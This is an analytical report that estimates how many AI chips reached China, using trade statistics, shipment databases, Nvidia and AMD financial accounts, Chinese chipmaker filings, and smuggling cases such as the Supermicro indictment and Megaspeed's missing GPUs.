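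Still, a surge this large is unlikely to consist of laptops, and Malaysia's own statistics also show a surge. The country's imports of capital goods (machinery and equipment) rose by 114% in April from a year earlier to 23.6 billion ringgit, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025). The increase of about 12.6 billion ringgit, or $2.9 billion at that month's exchange rate, is close to the value of the shipments from Taiwan. Capital goods include much besides computers, so the match may be partly a coincidence. It does suggest that the hardware formally entered Malaysia and wasn't just transferred between flights there, though the hardware may not have stayed, because a server counts as a capital good even if its owner later re-exports it.

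The simplest explanation is that companies were filling new data centers. Microsoft was about to open three in Malaysia as part of a $2.2 billion investment, and Alibaba's cloud business opened its third there that July. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because a US rule due to take effect in mid-May would have limited chip exports to Malaysia. The US government withdrew the rule only days before that date.

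The Johor factories' imports of components to assemble into servers for export probably don't explain most of the trade. In March 2025, Taiwan sent Malaysia $2.4 billion of goods coded as complete computer systems but only $61 million coded as computer parts. The parts trade had quadrupled in a year, so assembly was probably growing, but a factory that built servers from boards would import far more parts. The codes don't rule out production for export, because a factory can also import finished servers and install them in racks.

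The possibility that this hardware was being diverted to China alarmed American officials. They had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, its trade minister said in an interview that Fortune (2025) reported in March, a month before the record. China's records limit how much of the surge diversion can explain, at least for hardware that importers declared correctly. Taiwan shipped $11.3 billion of hardware to Malaysia in 2024 and the first four months of 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in all of 2024 and 2025. Even if every one of those servers had come from Taiwan in the first 16 months, two thirds of the Taiwanese hardware would have stayed in Malaysia or gone elsewhere.

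Chips that stayed in Malaysia could still have served Chinese developers. Fortune (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers. Customs records look the same in this case as under the first reading.

Satellite images and power records could help test whether the hardware stayed in Malaysia. At $31,000 per chip, $6.45 billion would buy about 206,000 chips. If each drew as much power as a Blackwell chip at Colossus 2, they would need around 450 megawatts of IT power, more than two and a half times the capacity now running at Huawei's Horinger campus. If new Malaysian data centers had far less capacity than that by late 2025, much of the hardware must have been in storage or have left the country.

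### Shipment-level databases

To find out who bought a server, analysts use commercial databases of individual shipments, because national totals don't identify buyers. Vendors compile these databases from customs declarations and shipping documents in countries that release them. A record may include the sender, the buyer, the date, the value and a written description of the goods. The description is especially valuable because it can include the chip model, which an HS code never does.

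The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) searched such records and found six shipments of Nvidia A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies. One route ran through Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies in 2024. The records also showed A100s reaching Vietnam from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan, so the researchers could trace the supply chain past the final seller. In national totals, this trade would have been a tiny part of Vietnam's computer exports to China.

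Knowing the importer also lets investigators compare a company's purchases with its equipment. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a news investigation quoted in *Diversion and resale*, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 gives investigators a specific company and number to ask about, but it doesn't prove that the chips went to China, since some might have been in storage or on their way to a site.

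The main weakness of shipment records is that they are incomplete. The six shipments that All Eyes on Wagner found were worth a total of $642,060, about 0.02% of the Malaysia gap. C4ADS (2026) also used shipment records, but it covered only six months of government data and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it says its findings almost certainly understate diversion. Many governments don't release such records at all. The United States releases cargo lists for ships but not for aircraft, so its public records can miss AI servers, which are valuable enough to ship by air.

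A search for "H100" would have missed the servers that the Malaysian exporters called "computer components", even in a country with good records. Shell companies can hide the real buyer, and a chip that crosses two borders may appear as two shipments. An analyst also can't scale up the shipments found to estimate a national total, because the records aren't a random sample. They overrepresent exporters who described their goods honestly, and the people moving the most restricted hardware have the strongest reasons to disguise it.

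## Company accounts as evidence of chips reaching China

Nvidia knows what it sold and who paid for it, so its accounts avoid the false descriptions that make customs records less reliable. But the accounts give revenue in dollars, not the number of chips sold, and Nvidia groups that revenue by facts about the customer rather than by where the chips run. In fiscal 2025, its revenue from China was $17.1 billion or $25.0 billion, depending on which fact about the customer it used to assign sales to a country.

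### One sale, four countries

A seller can assign a sale to the country where the buyer receives the invoice, where the goods are delivered, or where the buyer has its headquarters. An analyst usually wants to know where the chips end up running, which may be in none of these countries.

Suppose Beihe, the invented developer, ordered H20s in 2024 for its leased hall in Malaysia. Its Singapore office paid the invoice. Nvidia delivered the chips to a Taiwanese assembler, which built them into servers and sent them to Malaysia. The sale counts under Singapore by billing location, Taiwan by shipping destination, China by the customer's headquarters and Malaysia by where the chips are used. If the assembler had bought the chips and sold Beihe finished servers, the sale would also count under Taiwan by headquarters, and it would not appear under China in Nvidia's accounts.

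That last case is common because Nvidia looks only at its direct customers, which include server makers, distributors, assemblers and some cloud companies. Nvidia (2026) warns in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that the end customer's location and the shipping location may differ from the location of the direct customer's headquarters.

### The recast figures for fiscal 2025

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 covers roughly February 2024 to January 2025. Its annual report for that year sorted revenue by billing location. In the autumn of 2025, Nvidia switched to sorting it by the location of customers' headquarters, which it considered a better picture of its business, and restated earlier years. The restated figures appear in *Segment Information* in its fiscal 2026 annual report.

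| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By billing location | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no separate line | |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | |
| **Total** | **130.5** | **130.5** | |

The Singapore line had attracted suspicion because a small country seemed to be buying 18% of Nvidia's output. According to a footnote in the original report, customers centralised their invoicing there and Nvidia almost always shipped the goods elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion.

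The restatement supports that explanation. It moved a combined $27.2 billion out of Singapore and "Other", with 60% going to the United States and 29% to China. If the Singapore invoices had mostly come from Chinese companies, China's share would have been much larger.

The extra $7.9 billion attributed to China shows that companies based in China or Hong Kong were paying for a lot of Nvidia products through offices elsewhere. The true amount could be higher, because $7.9 billion is a net change, and sales to foreign companies with billing addresses in China would have been subtracted from China's total. The practice also seems to have grown quickly, since the same change of basis added only about $2 billion for fiscal 2024, raising Nvidia's China revenue from $10.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

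The $7.9 billion may include products that went to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia or into laptops for sale in Europe, so it doesn't show that $7.9 billion of AI chips reached China. The restatement also doesn't rule out smuggling through Singapore. If a smuggler buys servers from an American manufacturer, Nvidia's direct customer is the manufacturer, so the new basis counts Nvidia's sale as American even if the servers end up in Shenzhen.

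### Chinese revenue without many AI chips

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in fiscal 2026 was $19.7 billion, although the United States stopped unlicensed H20 sales in April 2025. Licensed sales in the rest of that fiscal year were only about $60 million. About $50 million of that came in the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary of *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

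Timing is part of the explanation, because Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, before the ban took effect. The quarterly figures show how much remains after that. Some of these figures come from subtracting one published total from another.

| Quarter ending | Revenue from Chinese customers | H20 or H200 sales | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $5.1 billion |
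| July 2025 | $4.0 billion | none to China | $4.0 billion |
| October 2025 and January 2026 together | $6.0 billion | about $0.06 billion | $6.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $4.6 billion | little or none | about $4.6 billion |
| July 2026 | $7.9 billion | less than $0.9 billion | at least $7.0 billion |

About $15 billion of fiscal 2026's Chinese revenue therefore came from something other than H20s. The true figure may be higher, because a Chinese company could have bought some of the $4.6 billion of H20s through a Taiwanese assembler.

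Gaming chips are an obvious possible explanation for the $15 billion. Chinese companies use Nvidia's gaming chips in graphics cards and computers, many of which they sell abroad. Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centers was $22.2 billion in fiscal 2026, so Chinese customers would have to account for about two thirds of it to explain the whole $15 billion. That share seems high but not impossible.

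The same explanation fails for the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia now splits all its revenue into Data Center and Edge Computing, which covers everything else, including gaming, workstations and cars. Edge Computing brought in $7.2 billion worldwide, and Chinese customers would have had to buy 97% of that to account for at least $7.0 billion of Chinese revenue. Some of that $7.0 billion must therefore have come from data center products, even though shipments of Hopper-generation chips to China, including the H20 and H200, were under 1% of Data Center revenue.

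Nvidia doesn't identify the products or the customers. The products could include networking equipment, which is a large part of what Nvidia sells to data centers, or newer chips that a server maker headquartered in China installed in machines for customers elsewhere. Lenovo, founded in Beijing and listed in Hong Kong, sells servers worldwide. Chips in servers sold this way would count as Chinese revenue but add nothing to China's computing power. Dividing the $7.9 billion by a chip price would therefore give a large but probably meaningless estimate of the number of chips.

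Nvidia's total revenue has continued to rise since July, reaching a reported $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that Reuters reported for the quarter would be about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Nvidia's forecasts can also understate its sales to China. In August, the company assumed no revenue from data center chips in China for the October quarter, which then included those $2.4 billion of sales. It has made the same assumption for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's summary, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia may forecast zero only because it doesn't want to promise investors sales that either government could block.

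This evidence depends on the accounts being accurate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* summarises newspaper reports that American securities regulators have opened an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. The *Wall Street Journal* couldn't establish the inquiry's precise focus, and nothing published so far connects it to the geographic figures.

### Counting the H20s

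The H20 is the easiest Nvidia product to count in China because Nvidia designed it for that market. The count comes from a simple division:

number of chips = revenue from the chip ÷ average price

About $18 billion of sales at $12,000 each gives the 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's total, or about 220,000 H100e.

Nvidia published neither the $18 billion nor the $12,000. Epoch AI (You et al.) starts from Nvidia's revenue from data center computing, which excludes most networking equipment and was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. It attributes about 13% of this, or $13.3 billion, to the H20. Adding the $4.6 billion from spring 2025 gives $17.9 billion.

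The price estimates come from press reports, which mostly put the H20 at $12,000 to $15,000 in 2024. The assumed range is $10,000 to $15,000 for that year and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. A central price of $12,200 gives 1.09 million chips in fiscal 2025, and one of $11,400 gives 0.40 million in spring 2025. The total would be about 1.2 million chips (185,000 H100e) if every chip had sold at the top of that year's range, and about 1.8 million (270,000 H100e) if every chip had sold at the bottom.

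The count of 1.5 million was calculated from a price near $12,000, so dividing the revenue by the count gives that price again and doesn't confirm the count. A better check is an analysts' estimate, which Reuters reported in February 2025, that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. That estimate may draw on the same price reports.

The 13% share is a weaker assumption than the price. You et al. note that China made up about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, which is its share on the old billing basis ($17.1 billion out of $130.5 billion). On the headquarters basis, China's share is 19%. Using 19% would raise the total to 2 million H20s and 300,000 H100e, a third more than the standard estimate, with no new information about H20s. The lower share seems closer to the truth, since it fits the analysts' estimate and the higher one includes gaming products and goods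 for other countries. But neither share measures H20 sales directly.

You et al. handle the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo estimate, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and collects the results. This method can't correct an assumption that is wrong in every draw, such as a revenue share calculated on the wrong basis.

The method has one outside test. Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, which was 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which was 15% too low.

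The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026, You and colleagues found an error in their code that had made prices too high. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to its original value. That was a reasonable use of Huang's disclosure, but they can't also use it to test the prices they chose to fit it. And because Huang left out China, they can't use his figures to test the H20 count at all.

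Errors about which chips China bought can have little effect on an estimate of its computing power if the chips provide similar compute per dollar. Before October 2023 Nvidia sold both the A800 and the H800 there, and its accounts don't separate them. A billion dollars would have bought 100,000 A800s at $10,000 each or about 33,000 H800s at $30,000 each. An A800 counts as about 0.32 H100e and an H800 as 1, so the total would be about 32,000 H100e if China bought only A800s and 33,000 if it bought only H800s. The H20 is an exception because it provides much less compute per dollar.

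### The $4.5 billion charge

When the United States required a licence for the H20, Nvidia was left with chips and parts it couldn't sell in China. In the quarter to April 2025 it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for "excess inventory and purchase obligations", meaning goods it already had and supplier orders it couldn't cancel.

A charge of this kind is based on cost, so dividing $4.5 billion by the H20's selling price would give far too few chips. If Nvidia's gross margin on the H20 was 50%, the lost goods would have sold for $9 billion, which corresponds to 750,000 chips. At a 75% margin, close to the company's overall margin in 2026, they would have sold for $18 billion, or 1.5 million chips.

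Nvidia's statements at the time suggest a figure towards the lower end. In May 2025 it reported that it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter just ended and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Assuming the charge covered the cost of those $10.5 billion of sales, the gross margin was about 57% and the lost supply was around 875,000 chips, or 130,000 H100e. Without the ban, China's stock of H20s could have grown by more than half in a few months.

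None of those chips belong in an estimate of Chinese compute. Many were probably never finished, since a commitment to buy memory or silicon wafers counts as a purchase obligation. Nvidia had first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion and reduced it after finding other uses for some materials. It also sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China that summer, so even a correct count of H20s would include some sold outside China.

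### H200 sales and the Hong Kong stockpile

Analysts can also check a press report against the accounts. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026. In its report for the quarter to July, Nvidia said it had shipped only "small amounts" of licensed H200s, a fraction of what the licences allowed. Those shipments brought in less than 1% of Data Center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Adding the $2.4 billion reported for the following quarter gives total sales of at most $3.3 billion.

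You et al. put the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 between $22,000 and $30,000. At those prices, $3.3 billion would buy between 110,000 and 150,000 chips. It would buy 600,000 only if each chip cost about $5,500.

Both reports could be accurate if Nvidia still owned most of the stockpile. A company records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips waiting in Nvidia's warehouse would count as inventory. At a 75% gross margin, 450,000 unsold H200s would have cost Nvidia about $3 billion to make, which could easily fit within its $31.6 billion of inventory in July. However, the licences require an inspection in the United States before shipment and a 25% tariff that Nvidia hasn't been able to pass on to buyers. It would be odd for the company to pay the tariff on hundreds of thousands of chips with no firm buyer.

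The sources may instead have counted orders, or included other companies' chips. Until someone explains the difference, 150,000 is a safer upper limit for the H200s that Chinese customers had bought under the licences. Nvidia recorded a $0.4 billion charge for H200s in the first half of fiscal 2027 because demand had fallen, which fits small sales better than a large stockpile of paid-for chips.

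### AMD's MI308

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in selling AI chips to other companies, designed the MI308 for China. AMD's accounts reveal less than Nvidia's because they combine AI chips and ordinary server processors in one data center total. You et al. estimate that AI chips made up 47% of this total in late 2024 and between 25% and 40% in the second quarter of 2025. They are less sure of their 2025 figures than of those for 2024, which they could check against AMD's disclosure that its AI chip sales exceeded $5 billion that year.

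The United States blocked exports of AMD's MI308 to China in April 2025, along with the H20. AMD recorded a charge of $800 million and expected to lose $1.5–1.8 billion of revenue that year. The MI308 is based on the MI300X, which costs $10,000 to $15,000. At that price, the lost sales would amount to 100,000–180,000 chips. AMD had clearly planned for substantial sales in China, but You et al. think it is unclear whether the company shipped the MI308 in large numbers before the ban.

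AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, after receiving licences. At $10,000–15,000 per chip, this would be 26,000–39,000 chips. Some of them came from inventory AMD had written off in the spring, so chips that a company has written off may still reach China later.

AMD's total revenue from China can't fill the gaps. It includes sales of processors for ordinary computers, and AMD assigns revenue by billing location, so the figure has the same weaknesses as Nvidia's old ones.

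### Server makers

Most buyers receive Nvidia chips inside servers that another company assembled. The server makers' accounts could show where the chips went next, but adding their revenue to Nvidia's would count the chips twice. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight H100s in a server cost about $195,000 and the whole server about $270,000. Nvidia would record the first amount as revenue and the server maker the second, for a total of about $465,000 on a $270,000 server.

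Accounting rules can also make an assembler's revenue for the same work depend on who buys the chips. An assembler that buys the chips and resells them in a server normally records the full price. If the customer supplies the chips, the assembler may record only its fee. Revenue of $270,000 per server under the first arrangement might be only a few thousand dollars under the second. An assembler's AI revenue can therefore rise or fall sharply because a contract changed, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

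American server makers report revenue by location in too little detail to help much with China. Dell splits its revenue between the United States and foreign countries. Supermicro uses broad regions such as Asia, which would combine a sale in Japan with one in Malaysia. Purchases by an alleged smuggler, like those in the American indictment involving Supermicro servers, would also appear under the declared buyer.

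Revenue figures from Taiwanese assemblers are available quickly because companies listed in Taiwan publish them every month. An analyst can compare a jump in revenue at Wiwynn or Quanta with Taiwan's exports for the same month. If both rise together, new servers are a more likely cause than a change in customs codes, but the figures don't show who the final buyer is.

Nvidia's accounts partly show where the products bought by the Taiwanese companies end up, but only for the companies as a group. They bought $42.3 billion of Nvidia's products in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from them was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24%, up to about $10 billion, was for customers elsewhere, including Taiwan, Japan and the Gulf states, and could include China or the Malaysian data centers that Chinese companies rent. No published account divides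 it further. In the quarter to July 2026, Taiwanese customers bought $27.0 billion of Nvidia's products, three times as much as a year earlier.

Inspur, a large server maker listed in Shenzhen, probably has the most useful accounts for servers inside China. Its revenue shows whether Chinese demand for servers is rising, and its inventory may show whether it is stockpiling parts before a ban. But its servers contain both foreign and Chinese chips, and many contain no AI chips at all. Lenovo reports its server business separately from its laptops, and its sales in China separately from sales elsewhere, but it doesn't report server sales in China, which is the figure an analyst needs.

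An analyst who learns a server's price from another source can estimate how many chips a contract covers. Reuters reported that servers with eight H800s sold for 2 million yuan, about $280,000. A disclosed contract for 280 million yuan of such servers would imply 140 servers and 1,120 chips. Listed Chinese companies announce large contracts individually, so these notices are often more useful than the annual accounts.

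### Chinese chipmakers

Most of Huawei's domestic competitors were small when the H20 was on sale, according to Chinese chipmakers' filings. Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren reported combined revenue of about 2.7 billion yuan (roughly $370 million) for 2024, about 3% of what Chinese customers seem to have spent on H20s in the same period. Hygon reported more, at 9.2 billion yuan, but that figure includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips.

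Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was 2.9 billion yuan, more than forty times as much as a year earlier. An estimate based on the 2024 accounts would miss nearly all of that, and an annual total would not show how late in the year the chips arrived.

A prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, is often more useful than an annual report. Chinese exchanges expect it to cover several years of sales, the main customers and sometimes the number of units sold. MetaX's prospectus reported cumulative sales of more than 25,000 chips by early 2025, on revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan. That is about 45,000 yuan ($6,200) per chip, although some of the revenue came from complete servers.

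The number of MetaX chips is known, so an analyst can calculate their price from it instead of having to guess a price to estimate the number, as with Nvidia. The number also sets an upper limit on the chips' compute. Even if every MetaX chip had matched an H100, which none did, they would have added 25,000 H100e, a ninth of what the H20s provided.

The filings are less clear about who uses the chips. Companies may replace customers' names with labels such as "Customer A" if they can justify keeping the names secret. When a customer is named, it may be a distributor. High revenue doesn't show that the chips are in use, since a sale to a local government's data center counts the same as a sale to a busy cloud company.

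Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, isn't listed on any stock exchange and has no prospectus. It publishes annual accounts, but they don't give the number of Ascend chips sold. You and colleagues therefore had to choose between outside estimates for 2025:

| Source of the estimate | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 |
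| Bloomberg | no figure | about 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for all Ascend chips | included in the total |
| You and colleagues' choice | about 200,000 | about 600,000 |

They stayed close to SemiAnalysis's figures because its work was the most detailed. They suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, since Huawei had also been using imported memory and silicon from TSMC.

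Their estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000, which looks too narrow. Under the same assumptions about speed, Bernstein's figures would give about 390,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of the interval, and the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would give less than 160,000 H100e. The interval mostly reflects doubts about the details of one account of Huawei's production, not the chance that another account is right.

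Chips that a company makes for its own use are even harder to count from its accounts, because they generate no reported sales. Alibaba and Baidu both design AI chips and run them in their own data centers. When one part of a group sells to another, accounting rules remove the sale from the group's revenue.

The same problem arises with Google in the United States, and You and colleagues solved it using the accounts of its supplier. Broadcom, which has Google's chips made, reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for fiscal 2024 and told investors that roughly 65–70% of such revenue came from custom processors, or about $8–8.5 billion. Meta had disclosed spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. You and colleagues subtracted Meta's spending, attributed the remaining $7–7.5 billion or so to Google, and divided it by an estimated price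 per chip to estimate the number of chips. For Alibaba or Baidu, the natural equivalent of Broadcom would be the Chinese foundry SMIC, but it reports revenue by broad uses such as smartphones and computers, without naming customers.

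## Chips that reach China outside legal channels

Nvidia records a smuggled chip as an ordinary sale to a server maker or cloud company outside China. Everyone who handles the chip afterwards has a reason to hide where it went, so estimators have to start from the known smuggling schemes and guess how many went undetected. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines counts of chips diverted outside China and chips sold on China's grey market, but excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

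### Adding up the known cases

Smugglers usually buy through a company in a third country that looks like a legitimate customer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS study, describes a case that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with its own website and email address, and rented space in a local data center. The chips stayed in the data center for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, and then went to China.

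Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten other cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| **Total** | **about 157,000** | **about 282,000** |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of the compute. The other cases range from a college student with six chips to a company with 10,000.

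A diverted chip may never reach China. Singapore's law minister said he didn't know for certain whether the $390 million of servers in one Singapore fraud case had stayed in Malaysia or gone on elsewhere, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of these went on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly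 filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies.

The $2.5 billion is what the company bought. Prosecutors give a figure for what reached China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, alleging that at least $510 million of servers went there in that period. They also allege that most of the company's orders ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of them did. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is 70,000 to 141,000 H100e, while the $510 million alone would be about 29,000.

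Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but the reporting on it doesn't establish how much hardware reached China. Liaw pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that Supermicro isn't a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators. In a statement quoted by CNN, the company said it had a "robust compliance program".

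### Megaspeed's missing chips

The assets of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, a count that Thairath Online traces to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Nvidia catalogued roughly 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 missing. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips reached China.

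No public evidence shows that any of the missing chips reached China. Timing could explain part of the gap. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips among Megaspeed's November 2025 imports. If the 136,000 includes these chips and they arrived after Nvidia's inspections, they would explain about a third of the gap. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that the missing hardware was in other warehouses, which it had since inspected, but it didn't say how many chips it had found there.

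Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed's chips aren't very reassuring. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that all the chips were where they should be. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found that Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's inspectors worked from the same count, they could have found every chip on their list and still missed tens of thousands. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

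The GB300s also arrived five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed. An analyst therefore can't assume that a customer's imports stop when Nvidia stops selling to it, though this doesn't show that the GB300s went to China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company together in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, 2026. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia for information about Megaspeed and the Supermicro servers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Jerusalem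 Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences related to suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for playing down her role in the company and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful". It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that matched serial numbers to import records could resolve most of the uncertainty. Because of the alleged trick with the stickers, inspectors would also need to switch the servers on.

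### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI reduces the compute in the known cases to allow for doubtful allegations, then scales it up for schemes that nobody has detected:

smuggled compute = compute believed to have reached China × accuracy of reporting ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that has been discovered. Epoch AI draws each input at random many times, but midpoints show roughly how the calculation works. Three quarters of the Supermicro compute is 106,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's is 55,500, and the other cases add 30,000, for about 191,000 in total. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reporting, leaves 153,000, and dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, perhaps because its draws don't centre on these midpoints.

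The table shows the results of the same calculation with other detection rates, assuming that either none or all of Megaspeed's missing chips are in China. All totals are in H100e.

| Detection rate | No Megaspeed chips in China | Half in China | All in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

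The detection rate alone can change the total eightfold. If half of Megaspeed's chips are in China, detection rates of 80% and 10% give totals close to the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for this method, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the interval's width therefore seems to come from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10–80% for that rate, but a footnote gives 10–60%.

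Megaspeed's missing chips also change the total by 360,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25%, more than three times the chips' own computing power of 111,000 H100e. The change is this large because the formula assumes that for every scheme that was detected, others three times as large in total stayed hidden.

That assumption creates a problem whenever investigators uncover another scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported new charges in November 2026 over 917 smuggled servers. At eight H100s each, they would hold about 7,300 H100e. If an analyst added them to the case list and kept the detection rate at 25%, the estimated total would rise by about four times that amount, before any discount for accuracy. But the estimate for hidden schemes may already include those servers, in which case the discovery should raise the detection rate and leave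 the total unchanged.

### Where the 25% comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these crimes better comparisons than the drug trade because, like chip smuggling, they involve financial deception. It also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, since catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals.

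The comparison with tax is weak because a tax agency knows who its taxpayers are and can audit a random sample of them, which gives it some idea of what ordinary audits miss. Nobody can inspect a random sample of Chinese data centers. Corporate fraud usually has victims, such as shareholders, who have a reason to complain once they lose money, whereas the buyer and seller in a smuggling deal both want to keep it secret.

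American enforcement is also limited. According to Grunewald and Fist, a single export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, while Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly restrict investigations inside China. These are reasons to expect a rate below 25%.

However, large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. An order for tens of thousands of chips has to go through one of a few server makers, and Nvidia, which has 80–95% of the AI chip market, often takes part in negotiating large orders. If investigators had detected 60% of the compute in schemes as large as the two main cases but only 15% in smaller ones, the midpoint calculation would give about 375,000 H100e instead of 610,000. These rates are illustrative, but applying a single detection rate to all schemes probably overstates how many schemes like the Supermicro case remain hidden.

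### Counting the sellers in China

A smuggled chip also has to reach a user in China, usually through a dealer. Since such sales are legal there, dealers can advertise and reporters can talk to them. This allows a second estimate:

smuggled chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

Epoch AI took the ranges for the first two inputs largely from Grunewald and Fist. In July 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors on Chinese online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. They assumed there were between 38 and 150 vendors, since some sellers might be fake or run several shops, while others might not advertise. They assumed a volume per vendor of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

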